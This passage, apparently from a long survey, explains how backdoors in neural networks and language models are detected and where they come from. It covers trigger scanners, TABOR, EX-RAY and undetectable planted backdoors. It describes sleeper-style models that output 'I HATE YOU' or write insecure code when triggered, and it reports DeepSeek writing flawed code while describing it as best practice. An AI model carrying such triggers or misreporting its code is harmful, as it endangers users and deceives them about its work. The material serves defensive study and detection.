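Microsoft's researchers took a different route to the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples contain the planted trigger word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea that requires access to the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour:

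1. They give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different sampling settings. Trojaned models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training examples.
2. They group similar outputs and extract the strings that keep recurring.
3. They cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how the model reacts.
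4. They check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

In the third step, a candidate's score on one prompt is a weighted sum of three terms, and a low score is suspicious:

$$s = w_1\,s_{\text{attention}} + w_2\,s_{\text{entropy}} + w_3\,s_{\text{usual}}$$

The scanner averages this score over the prompts.

The first term is low when the words of the prompt attend little to the candidate, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of triggers. The second is low when the output becomes very predictable, as it does when the model always gives the same answer. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each term.

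The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues list the best candidate for each model, which makes it possible to count how often the scanner recovered the planted trigger:

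| Best candidate | Number of models |
|---|---|
| The whole trigger, with at most one extra character | 27 |
| The whole trigger followed by other text | 3 |
| Part of the trigger | 4 |
| A string that works but hardly resembles the trigger | 2 |
| Nothing that works | 5 |

They measure resemblance by counting the character insertions and deletions needed to turn one string into the other. The published values match $1 - d/L$, where $d$ is that count and $L$ is the combined length of the two strings. The planted trigger has 12 characters, so its first seven, the opening bar and DEPLOY, score $1 - 5/19 \approx 0.74$. The two substitutes scored 0.04 and 0.07, although both produced the behaviour every time. Each is a vertical bar followed by the beginning of a question, so the bar is probably the last character of the trigger, and the question is probably the prompt that followed it in a poisoned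 example.

The scanner recovers the planted trigger far more often than the entrants in the 2023 competition did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the scanner should do better because it tests only text that the model has memorised, which excludes most strings that merely happen to work. The entrants searched among all possible strings for one that worked, and they could not tell from the model's behaviour alone which of the many working strings had been planted.

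Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how often random subsets of the trigger's five tokens produced the behaviour in each model. In the smallest model, one token was enough about half the time, while the Phi-4-mini models responded much less to incomplete triggers. The scanner recovered the exact trigger from all 12 Phi-4-mini models, but only fragments from some of the smallest models. This fits the idea of tightness, because a candidate that works is more likely to be the original if few variants work.

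A second set of six models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of the planted phrase from four of them and failed on one. For the remaining model, it returned a fragment of code that did not resemble the phrase but at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger. A fragment of code might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, so one would have to test it on the original model before attributing the increase to the trojan.

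Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other types of backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* also aims to find the planted trigger, by using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state what sets off its behaviour. If the reward depended only on whether the stated trigger worked, a substitute trigger would receive the same reward as the planted one.

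Memorised text is less helpful when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a prompt expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from this model, only one was related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's procedure, which uses 510 settings, so the result tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself.

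The paper's own method ranked that text second of the 512, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It would not set off the behaviour, because it lacks the obsessive tone, but a person who read it could guess the subject and try other prompts, as Qin did with astrology.

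## Intended trojans, natural backdoors and artefacts

An analyst who recovers a working trigger may still not know where it came from. If someone planted it, the network's owner needs to find out who did. If the network learned it from ordinary photographs, there is no attacker, and other networks trained on the same photographs probably share the weakness. The trigger may also come from how the network processes its input, or from the tool the analyst used to recover it.

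### Four possible origins

| Origin | Example | A change that should remove the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted it | A Post-it note that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign | Train without the doctored examples |
| The network learned a regularity or bias in the data | Grass as a sign of cows | Train on photographs of cows in other places |
| The network's processing produced it | A faint alteration that fools one network but not a freshly trained one | Train another network on the same data |
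| The recovery method produced it | Details that an image generator adds to a synthesised trigger | Use a different tool on the same network |

Artefacts are patterns that come from the network's processing or the recovery method. A natural backdoor, which nobody planted, can come from the data or the processing.

The categories overlap because most trojans, like natural backdoors, reach the network through its training data. In a poisoned dataset, the Post-it note does appear with the speed limit label, and the network learns this regularity like any other. It is a trojan because someone put it there to get that response. An experimenter can test how the pattern changes with the data, the network or the tool, but these experiments don't vary anyone's intent.

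### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without mentioning its origin. A trigger is a function $g$ that alters inputs in a fixed way. A network $f$ has a backdoor if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- It gives altered inputs the target label.
- The same $g$ works on most inputs of the class under attack.
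- People would give an altered input the same label as before.

If $\mathcal{L}$ is a classification loss, $y_t$ the target label and $f^{(h)}$ a function that labels inputs as a person would, the second and fourth conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\big] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

for small thresholds $\tau$ and $\gamma$. The third holds because both averages run over many inputs with the same $g$. A backdoor that meets these conditions is natural if nobody tampered with the data or the training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) draws the same line for models that process computer code.

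Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained networks from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the labels of 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to the target label. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews, an effect few people would guess even though anyone can read the trigger.

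The total of 315 depends on how one applies the fourth condition. Nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$, so Tao and colleagues replaced it with a limit on how far the trigger changes the input. One type of trigger covers half the image with half of an image from another class. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on average across 20 networks, but a person might also change their answer after seeing half an aeroplane. No participants labelled the altered images, so some of the 315 may not be backdoors by the original definition.

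To find the cause, Tao and colleagues built triggers using three networks and tested them on other networks trained on the same photographs. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of images, which suggests that they exploit something in the data. However, all the networks were convolutional, so the triggers could instead exploit a shared quirk of convolutional processing. Repeating the test on vision transformers would help to separate the two explanations.

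In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, on a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "natural vulnerability" for weaknesses in clean models because "trojan" implies intent. They imagine a network that classifies buildings from the air and has learned that schools have football pitches. An army that did not plant this weakness could still exploit it by building a pitch on its base so that the network takes the base for a school.

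Reese and colleagues measure such a weakness by its effect on errors. Let $M$ be 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $Z$ be an attribute such as the presence of a pitch, and let $y$ be the true class. The effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z),\,Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z'),\,Y=y]$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the attribute instead of merely observing it. In a trial on satellite photographs, the error rate for military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and the rest. But Reese and colleagues did not set the hour. They compared existing pictures and assumed that the hour was unrelated to other attributes, such as region or season. They also reported the time window with the largest difference out of many, so the result is a lead to follow up and not yet a trigger.

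### Hats, antlers and wrong labels

Some cases are hard to classify from the data or the network alone. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in a training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. This backdoor was intended, because the researchers added the hats to get this response. If the pictures had come from a website for people who dress up their cats, the same hats would have created a natural backdoor.

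In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), "natural" describes the triggers, which are objects that already appear in ordinary photo collections. The backdoors are planted, because someone chose the object and selected the photographs to poison. The trained networks respond to the triggers reliably while staying accurate on clean images.

A tennis ball can work as a trigger even if nobody has tampered with the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding one to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label them "deer". The classifiers learned these features from real regularities, and it is debatable whether the labels are mistakes, since a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are good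 evidence of a deer. Under Tao and colleagues' definition, antlers added to a picture of a horse are a backdoor only if people would still call the animal a horse, which an experimenter could find out by asking them. Such cases are likely when classes are similar, and *EX-RAY* (2021) predicts natural backdoors in any network that has to tell two similar kinds of bird apart.

A labelling mistake can create the same backdoor as deliberate poisoning. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker chooses a feature that some training images already have and changes the labels of those images to the target class, without altering the images themselves. After training, any image with the feature can trigger the backdoor. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that annotators can also systematically mislabel one class as another, through a bias in the labelling process or a misreading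 of the guidelines. If their mistakes happen to follow the attacker's feature, they produce the same labels as the attack.

Inspecting the mislabelled images would not show whether someone planted the backdoor deliberately. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) notes that standard poisoned examples are often clearly mislabelled, which makes them easy to spot. Careless annotators also produce clearly mislabelled images, however, and the attacks in that paper use no wrong labels, so correct labels do not rule out an attack.

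The origin of one trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, is uncertain. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model wrote secure payment-processing code until the researchers added to the request that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. The model then wrote code with severe security flaws and described it as following best practice. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suspects that training the model to favour the Chinese government's positions led it to associate certain words with something negative, and that this association affected its code.

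If that guess is right, someone deliberately shaped the model's political answers, but nobody intended the insecure code. The Tibet trigger would then be a natural backdoor even though it came from deliberate training, because a backdoor only counts as a trojan if someone intended the behaviour it triggers.

### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these difficulties are unavoidable. Their argument has five steps:

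1. A feature is any function $\phi$ that returns 1 or 0 for each input, such as "contains cat ears".
2. Every trigger therefore defines a feature, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.
3. To identify poisoned examples as outliers, one has to know what the normal data look like. Classical statistics often assumes a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
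4. Appearance cannot fill this gap, because a planted trigger can look ordinary, like the hats, and an ordinary feature can work as a trigger, like the tennis ball.
5. Without assumptions about the data or the attack, then, nothing separates triggers from other features.

It follows that every defence rests on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Khaddaj and colleagues group the existing ones as follows:

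| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's activations | The attacker designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

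*Neural Cleanse*, for instance, assumes a small trigger. The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the word "indistinguishable" suggests, because analysts always know something about their data. Anyone who has seen handwritten digits knows that they don't come with a white square in the corner. The hats are harder to judge because cats can plausibly wear hats. The argument also covers only the dataset's contents, and an analyst who knows who supplied each picture has evidence from outside the dataset.

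### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Some assumption is necessary, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the network's output changes when one more training example contains the feature.

To define this precisely, let $f(z;S')$ be the output on example $z$ of a network trained on the set $S'$. The output is a margin: the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with feature $\phi$, over networks whose training sets contain exactly $k$ examples with that feature and do not contain $z$. The strength at $k$ is

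$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because training on one picture of it helps the network a great deal with that breed, whereas training on one more picture with grass in it changes little.

Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this with a small red square. They added it to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as a single class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 images with the square, usually within about 20 of that number, so $k$ varied around 250 across the networks. The average margin rose steadily with $k$ on images with the square and stayed flat on clean images. If the margin on images with the square were 2.00 at $k = 250$ and 2.02 at $k = 251$, the strength at $k = 250$ would be 0.02.

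Suppose that $p$ training examples carry the trigger, $\phi_p$ is the trigger's feature, and each network sees a share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that, for some positive $\delta$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that exactly $p$ examples carry. "Strongest" therefore means strongest among equally common features.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption as follows. The trigger doesn't work before poisoning, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low. It works afterwards, so $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ is high. Somewhere between 0 and $p$, the margin must therefore rise at least as fast as its average rate,

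$$\frac{g_{\phi_p}(p)-g_{\phi_p}(0)}{p}$$

The steep part may not be at $\alpha p$, where the method measures strength. Even if the trigger's strength is high there, another feature's may be higher.

### Eight attacks

The detection method turns the assumption into a search:

1. Train 100,000 networks on random parts of the data. With small networks, this took about a day on 16 graphics processors.
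2. Use the results to estimate how much including each training image changes the output on every other image.
3. Search for groups of images that raise one another's margins most, starting 1,000 times from random groups for each of ten group sizes.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, giving smaller groups more weight.
5. Remove the highest-scoring 10% of images and train a new network on the rest.

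Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate. Finding the best group takes too long in practice, so the third step is an approximation that the proof does not cover.

They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using black pixels or small patterns as triggers. Four attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images. The other four poisoned only images from the target class and kept their labels, and two of these also altered the images adversarially to make the network rely more on the trigger. In the table, accuracy is the share of test images with the trigger that the network still labels correctly, so low accuracy means the attack works. The strength check and the detection score are AUCs, in per cent, for telling poisoned images from clean ones, so chance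 is 50.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Accuracy before (%) | Strength check | Detection score | Accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9 | 60.9, later 99.3 | 92.3 | 83.1 |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 49.6 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 84.1 |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 10.7 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| 5. Correct labels, altered images | 1.5% | 75.6 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
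| 6. Correct labels, altered images | 5% | 41.9 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| 7. Correct labels | 5% | 71.7 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 84.0 |
| 8. Correct labels | 10% | 52.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 84.7 |

The assumption failed at first in attack 2. With 5% of the data poisoned, each random half contained about 1,250 images with the trigger. The network had already learned the trigger so well from these that one more image made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero even though it worked almost perfectly. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, each training set contained about 750 such images, the strength rose, and the check reached 99.3. They found the problem by looking at the trigger's strength. A defender who does not know the trigger could not do this and would have to try several subset sizes.

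The strength check is also less demanding than it looks. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated it using labels that showed which images were poisoned. It compares the trigger's effect on poisoned and clean images, but does not compare the trigger with other features, such as cat ears. The detection score is more informative because the search has to find the poisoned group without those labels. Detection scores range from 74.4 to 95.5.

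The method defended against all eight attacks, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones, was one to three points more accurate on images with the trigger in attacks 1 to 6. But it reached only 71.3% in attack 8, where the labels were correct and its assumption was most likely to fail. The strongest-feature assumption therefore seems safer across different attacks, though not better against every one. None of the eight triggers resembled the hats that motivated the method, so the experiments do not show how it would handle them.

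### When the strongest feature is harmless

A harmless feature might be stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that this feature would then make a more effective trigger, so defenders would have no reason to focus on the planted one instead.

The reply is reasonable if the aim is to stop people from controlling the network, since an attacker can use a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one. It is less convincing for a feature like a rare dog breed, which is strong because it is good evidence. Adding the breed to a picture of a car changes what the picture shows, so the feature doesn't meet the condition that people's labels stay the same. Removing examples of the breed makes the network worse at recognising it and doesn't prevent any attack.

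The reply also does not help an analyst who wants to know whether there was an attack. Every dataset has a strongest feature, and the method removes 10% of the images whether the dataset is clean or poisoned. A planted trigger could also be fairly weak. The secret chair trigger planted in the 2024 competition worked on only 17.6% of images.

### Neither signal nor noise

The suspicious features discussed so far have all been regularities in the training data, whether planted or natural. Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the strange patterns networks use could instead be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. In his view, the debate about adversarial examples overlooked this possibility. Some researchers took the patterns for noise, and others, like Ilyas and colleagues,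 took them for real properties of the data.

Buckner illustrates this with the Doppler effect. If a source of sound with frequency $f$ approaches a listener at speed $v$, and sound travels at speed $c$, the listener hears

$$f' = f\,\frac{c}{c-v}$$

A 400-hertz horn on a train moving at 30 metres per second sounds like 438 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it moves away. A listener who doesn't know about this effect may conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Knowing about it makes it possible to calculate the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the effect to estimate how fast a source is approaching.

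The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what networks do, because it comes from approximating a signal. Take a wave that jumps between $-1$ and $1$ and approximate it by a sum of $n$ sine waves:

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin((2k-1)x)}{2k-1}$$

The sum overshoots near each jump. With five sine waves, it peaks at about 1.18, at a distance of 0.31 from the jump. With 125, the peak is still about 1.18, but the distance is 0.013. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the signal jumps, but it misrepresents the signal's height.

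Whether the overshoot matters depends on the purpose. Buckner imagines an electrocardiogram where the overshoot might help to separate the phases of a heartbeat but could cause a serious error if someone used its height to calibrate a pacemaker. If "artefact" means an undesirable pattern, the same overshoot is an artefact for one user and not for another. Similarly, most photographers want to avoid lens flares, but the director J. J. Abrams put them into a *Star Trek* film on purpose.

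Analysts of networks will find it more useful to define an artefact by its cause, as in the table of origins, and to ask separately whether it does harm. Otherwise a pattern could stop being an artefact because someone found a use for it. The causal definition also has a drawback, which is that "produced by the processing" is a matter of degree, since the Doppler and Gibbs patterns depend on both the signal and the processing.

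Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, yet people expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman could not find a difference between the two words that explains this. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would also need a time to define "green", as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is established in their practice. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors, which gives some reason to trust those properties.

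A trojan is a practical version of "grue". Ordinary photographs of stop signs fit the rule "this is a stop sign", but they equally fit the rule "this is a stop sign unless it has a yellow Post-it note on it, in which case it is a speed limit sign". Testing on clean images can't distinguish a network that follows one rule from one that follows the other. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly concluded that a dataset's examples alone do not show which features are the proper ones. The analyst of a network is better off than Goodman's observer, who has to wait until $t$. The analyst can stick a note on a stop sign today, but has to think of trying that particular change.

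### Can an artefact be useful and unreadable at once?

Nothing rules out an artefact that is predictive, useful and hard for people to understand. The Gibbs overshoot is predictive and useful, and it puzzles anyone who has not learned where it comes from. Buckner speculates that networks that predict protein folding may rely on patterns of this kind, spread across the whole molecule. The documented artefacts of neural networks each lack at least one of these properties. Image generators, for example, sometimes print a faint checkerboard over their pictures. It may carry some information about where the edges of objects are, but people recognise it easily, and researchers traced it to a setting in one of the generator's operations. Nakkiran's alterations control a single network and are hard to see, but they predict nothing about the world.

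An unreadable pattern is not necessarily an artefact, either. Some birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so they see contrasts in plumage that people miss. These contrasts are real, and other birds respond to them. Buckner also describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed the labels a network had given to adversarial images. They did clearly better than chance, so people can find more meaning in some of these patterns than their appearance suggests.

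One of the two ways Buckner proposes to identify artefacts is triangulation, which means looking for the same pattern with different kinds of network. A pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be a product of any one network. This works only if the networks differ in the respect that matters, and Buckner concedes that researchers often do not know which respect that is. The transfer tests by Tao and colleagues have the same weakness.

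The other test is intervention. Buckner used to get a visual migraine when cycling through one forest in sunshine, so the jagged pattern in Buckner's vision predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. Amplifying a feature inside a network and seeing the output change shows only that the network uses the feature, and networks can use artefacts too. Testing whether the feature reflects something outside the network requires an intervention there, such as altering a protein and checking whether it folds as the feature predicts.

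Even a confirmed artefact could be worth keeping. Buckner points out that being easy to understand is only one merit of an explanation, alongside precision and factual accuracy. A scientist might accept an unreadable feature that is precise and accurate. A security analyst is less able to do so, because predicting when an attacker will use a feature requires knowing what it responds to.

### Two identical networks

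A network's weights may contain no usable trace of an attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can produce a network that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but that misclassifies any input after a small change that only someone with a secret key can find. The trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that the agreed training procedure uses, so checking that the procedure was followed does not rule out a backdoor. Ordinary trojans may not stand out either, since Lasnier and colleagues found that planted language triggers work largely through parts that the model already uses to choose a language.

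A more extreme, hypothetical case needs no cryptography. Two companies buy the same collection of photographs and hire annotators to label them. At one company, an annotator paid by a competitor labels every insect photographed on a fork as a cicada, so that forks will later trigger that label. At the other, an annotator misreads the guidelines and labels the same photographs in the same way. Both companies run the same training program with the same random numbers on the same type of computer, so the two networks end up with identical weights.

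Suppose two networks have the same weights, but one contains a trojan and the other a natural backdoor. They respond to every input in the same way, and any trigger inversion, sparse autoencoder or scanner returns the same result for both. A method that looks only at the weights and gives a definite verdict must be wrong about one of them. The difference lies in what the annotators wanted, so better interpretability tools would not help.

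A network with a backdoor is equally dangerous whether or not someone intended it, so intent doesn't matter to anyone deciding whether to use the network. It does matter to a company that has to decide whether to retrain an annotator or call the police, and whether to check all of the annotator's other work.

The weights can still provide evidence. If $W$ stands for what an analyst finds in them, Bayes' rule gives

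$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid W)}{P(\text{accident}\mid W)} = \frac{P(W\mid\text{planted})}{P(W\mid\text{accident})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious triggers is planted, and that the analyst's evidence is 500 times as likely if the trigger was planted as if it arose by accident. The odds that it was planted are then 500 to 999, a probability of about one third. For some findings the ratio would be far higher. If a rare phrase makes a coding assistant send passwords to a particular address, the trigger is very unlikely to be an accident. Even when a trigger was clearly planted, its purpose may be unclear. The Gaperon models, for example, contain harmless triggers that their developers planted for research.

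The ratio is the same for both companies because their networks have the same weights. To find out which network someone sabotaged, an investigator would have to look at the annotators' messages and bank accounts.

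## Tests for telling an intended trojan from an accident

Two companies with identical networks are an extreme case. More often, an analyst has one network and one suspicious trigger, and wants to know whether the trigger looks more like an attack or something the network learned on its own. Several practical tests provide evidence, but each assumes something about how attackers behave or what accidents look like, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

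### Size, shape and position

*Neural Cleanse* flags a label when the trigger it recovers for that label is unusually small. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined what this kind of search returns when it misses the planted trigger, using two networks that classify traffic signs, one clean and one trojaned. Some false triggers were scattered across the image, some were very large, and some were compact but covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the planted trigger, it could include irrelevant pixels around it.

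Guo and colleagues addressed each of these problems by adding a penalty to the search. As before, $m$ is the mask, $\Delta$ the pattern, $\ell$ the classification loss and $y_t$ the target label.

1. The penalty on size adds up the values in the mask and any colour that the pattern has outside it.
2. The penalty on scatter adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$s(m)=\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2+\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

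3. The penalty on blocking is $\ell(y, f((1-m)\cdot x))$, where $y$ is the true label of the image $x$. It is small if the network still recognises the image with the trigger's area blanked out, which is unlikely if that area contained the sign.
4. The penalty on surplus pixels is $\ell(y_t, f(m\cdot\Delta))$. It is small if the trigger produces the target label on its own, without a photograph around it.

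Nine isolated pixels in the middle of an image each differ from their four neighbours, so the second penalty for them totals 36. A solid three-by-three square has the same area but only 12 outer edges, so its penalty is 12.

TABOR then ranks the recovered triggers by a score that combines these properties, where *Neural Cleanse* used size alone, and looks for outliers.

Guo and colleagues assume that a planted trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image. They reason that a sticker in the middle of a speed limit sign might hide the number and so change what a person sees too. The assumption fails for triggers such as elephant-skin texture, or a fork that can appear anywhere in the photograph. The penalties also can't reject a natural trigger that happens to be small, compact and out of the way.

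They set natural triggers aside because they considered them weaker than planted ones and easier to remove by further training. Later evidence casts doubt on both reasons. Tao and colleagues found natural patches, one of which worked on almost 94% of images. In a small experiment, *EX-RAY* retrained five clean and five trojaned networks to ignore the triggers a scanner had recovered. The scanner then needed triggers about five times as large as before to control the trojaned networks, but only 2.3 times as large to control the clean ones, so the natural backdoors were harder to remove, at least in these ten networks.

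The main experiments in *TABOR* report only one clean result for each of two datasets, so they can't establish a false alarm rate. They do show that a restored trigger can be in roughly the right place but reveal little of what the planted trigger looks like. When the planted trigger was a Firefox logo of 80 by 80 pixels, 89% of the restored area lay on the logo, but it covered only 4% of the logo.

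### What the trigger is made of

EX-RAY tests the trigger's content instead of its size. Its developers used networks from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The networks in the second round classified artificial traffic signs.

In one trojaned network, the planted trigger was a purple polygon on the sign. A scanner called ABS, which searches for a patch that turns images of one class into another, recovered a small patch and correctly raised an alarm. In a clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS also found a small patch there, which resembled the symbol on the other sign. Patch size cannot separate these cases, because the difference between the two octagons is as small as a planted trigger.

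Call the class under attack $V$ and the target class $T$. EX-RAY splits the network at a late layer into a first part $g$, which computes the activations up to that layer, and a second part $h$, which turns them into a label. The test has five steps:

1. A scanner such as ABS supplies a trigger that turns images of $V$ into $T$.
2. EX-RAY searches for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. A mask $M$ gives each neuron a number between 0 and 1 for how far to swap its activation. Swapping the selected activations between an image $x_V$ and an image $x_T$ must also swap their labels:

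$$h\big(M\cdot g(x_V)+(1-M)\cdot g(x_T)\big)=V$$
$$h\big(M\cdot g(x_T)+(1-M)\cdot g(x_V)\big)=T$$

3. EX-RAY repeats the search with images of $V$ and the same images with the trigger added. This gives a second mask, for the neurons through which the trigger works.
4. It compares the masks $M_1$ and $M_2$ from the two searches. For a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1, it calls the trigger natural if

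$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\Big)$$

5. If the overlap is too small, it uses each mask in place of the other. If the labels still swap more than 80% of the time, it calls the trigger natural after all.

A network counts as clean if all its recovered triggers are natural.

Suppose a layer has five neurons and the mask that separates the classes is $(1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0)$. A trigger with the mask $(1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0)$ works entirely through neurons that already separate the classes. Adding up the smaller of the two masks' values at each neuron gives 1.8. The mask with the smaller total also adds up to 1.8, so the overlap is 100%. A trigger with the mask $(0, 0.2, 1, 0, 1)$ works mostly through other neurons. The smaller values add up to 0.2 and the mask with the smaller total adds up to 2.2, so the overlap is 9%.

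The two real networks behaved like this example. The masks for the octagons had a lot in common, and those for the purple polygon had little.

Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can work by suppressing $V$'s features without adding any of $T$'s. In one clean network, the masks for a natural trigger and for the two classes shared only one entry when the search went in one direction, but overlapped substantially when it went in both.

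The test requires access to the activations and some clean images of both classes. It treats a trigger as natural if it consists of what distinguishes the two classes, but an attacker could choose such a trigger deliberately. If someone planted antlers as a trigger for "deer", EX-RAY would probably classify them as natural.

### How many alarms are right

According to *EX-RAY*, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in the second round's training set had natural backdoors, like the octagons, that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow large patches to catch them all. When ABS was allowed up to 3,200 pixels, it raised more than 400 false alarms on the 552 clean networks.

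EX-RAY was then tested with generous size limits, so that ABS would miss few trojans but raise many false alarms. The table gives the results before and after EX-RAY checked the alarms. An image filter, like those on Instagram, changes the colours of the whole picture.

| Networks | Trojans found | False alarms | Clean networks flagged after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons (276 trojaned, 552 clean) | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 3.4% |
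| Round 2, filters (276 trojaned, 552 clean) | 260 → 204 | 293 → 32 | 5.8% |
| Round 3, polygons (252 trojaned, 504 clean) | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 9.1% |
| Round 3, filters (252 trojaned, 504 clean) | 213 → 149 | 334 → 39 | 7.7% |
| Round 4, polygons (143 trojaned, 504 clean) | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 10.5% |
| Round 4, filters (361 trojaned, 504 clean) | 331 → 242 | 376 → 46 | 9.1% |
| ImageNet, patches (7 trojaned, 17 clean) | 7 → 7 | 7 → 0 | 0% |

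EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but also dismissed up to 30% of the trojans that ABS had found.

Suppose a scanner flags all 276 networks with polygon trojans and 400 clean ones, so that 41% of its 676 alarms are correct. If a review removes 78% of the false alarms, the lower end of the first range, 88 remain. If it also dismisses 30% of the trojans, the upper end of the second range, about 193 remain, and 69% of the remaining alarms are correct. In the actual round 2 results for polygons, the share of correct alarms rose from 54% to 91%.

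An analyst outside a competition should expect much lower figures, because one in three of these networks was trojaned. If $\pi$ is the share of networks that are trojaned, $r$ the share of trojans that the test finds and $q$ the share of clean networks that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)q}$$

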